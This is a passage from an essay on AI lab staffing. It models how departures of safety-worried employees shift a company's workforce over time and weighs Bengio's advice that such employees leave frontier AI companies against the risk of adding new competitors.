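Two resignations among thousands of employees don't establish a trend. To find one, researchers would have to know how worried the employees who left had been, and compare them with those who stayed. Even a modest difference in departure rates could matter over time. Suppose 30% of a company's 1,000 employees are very worried about catastrophe. Each year 20% of the worried and 10% of the others leave, and 30% of their replacements are worried. The worried share will fall to between 22% and 23% after five years and eventually settle near 18%. If the company's reputation also deters worried applicants, so that only 15% of new recruits are worried, the share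 will settle near 8%.

Bengio advises people who prioritize safety to leave the frontier companies. Their departure would deprive the companies of talent and could alert the public. In *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*, he said that the companies admit the risks but offer no convincing technical solutions. From that point of view, a worried employee who stays is mostly helping a dangerous project. The main difficulty with his advice is that OpenAI's employees were able to overturn a board decision in 2023, and a staff with few worried people is unlikely to use that power to make a leader slow down.

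People who leave may also start competitors, so trying to escape one company's race can add another company to it. Amodei and his co-founders left OpenAI to found Anthropic, and Sutskever and Murati later left OpenAI to start their own companies. Others have moved to organizations that check developers' work. Benton, who thinks competition pushes every frontier company to spend too little on safety, left Anthropic's safety team to join METR, an independent evaluator. Two weeks later, Amodei named METR as an example of the outside evaluators who could work inside AI companies.
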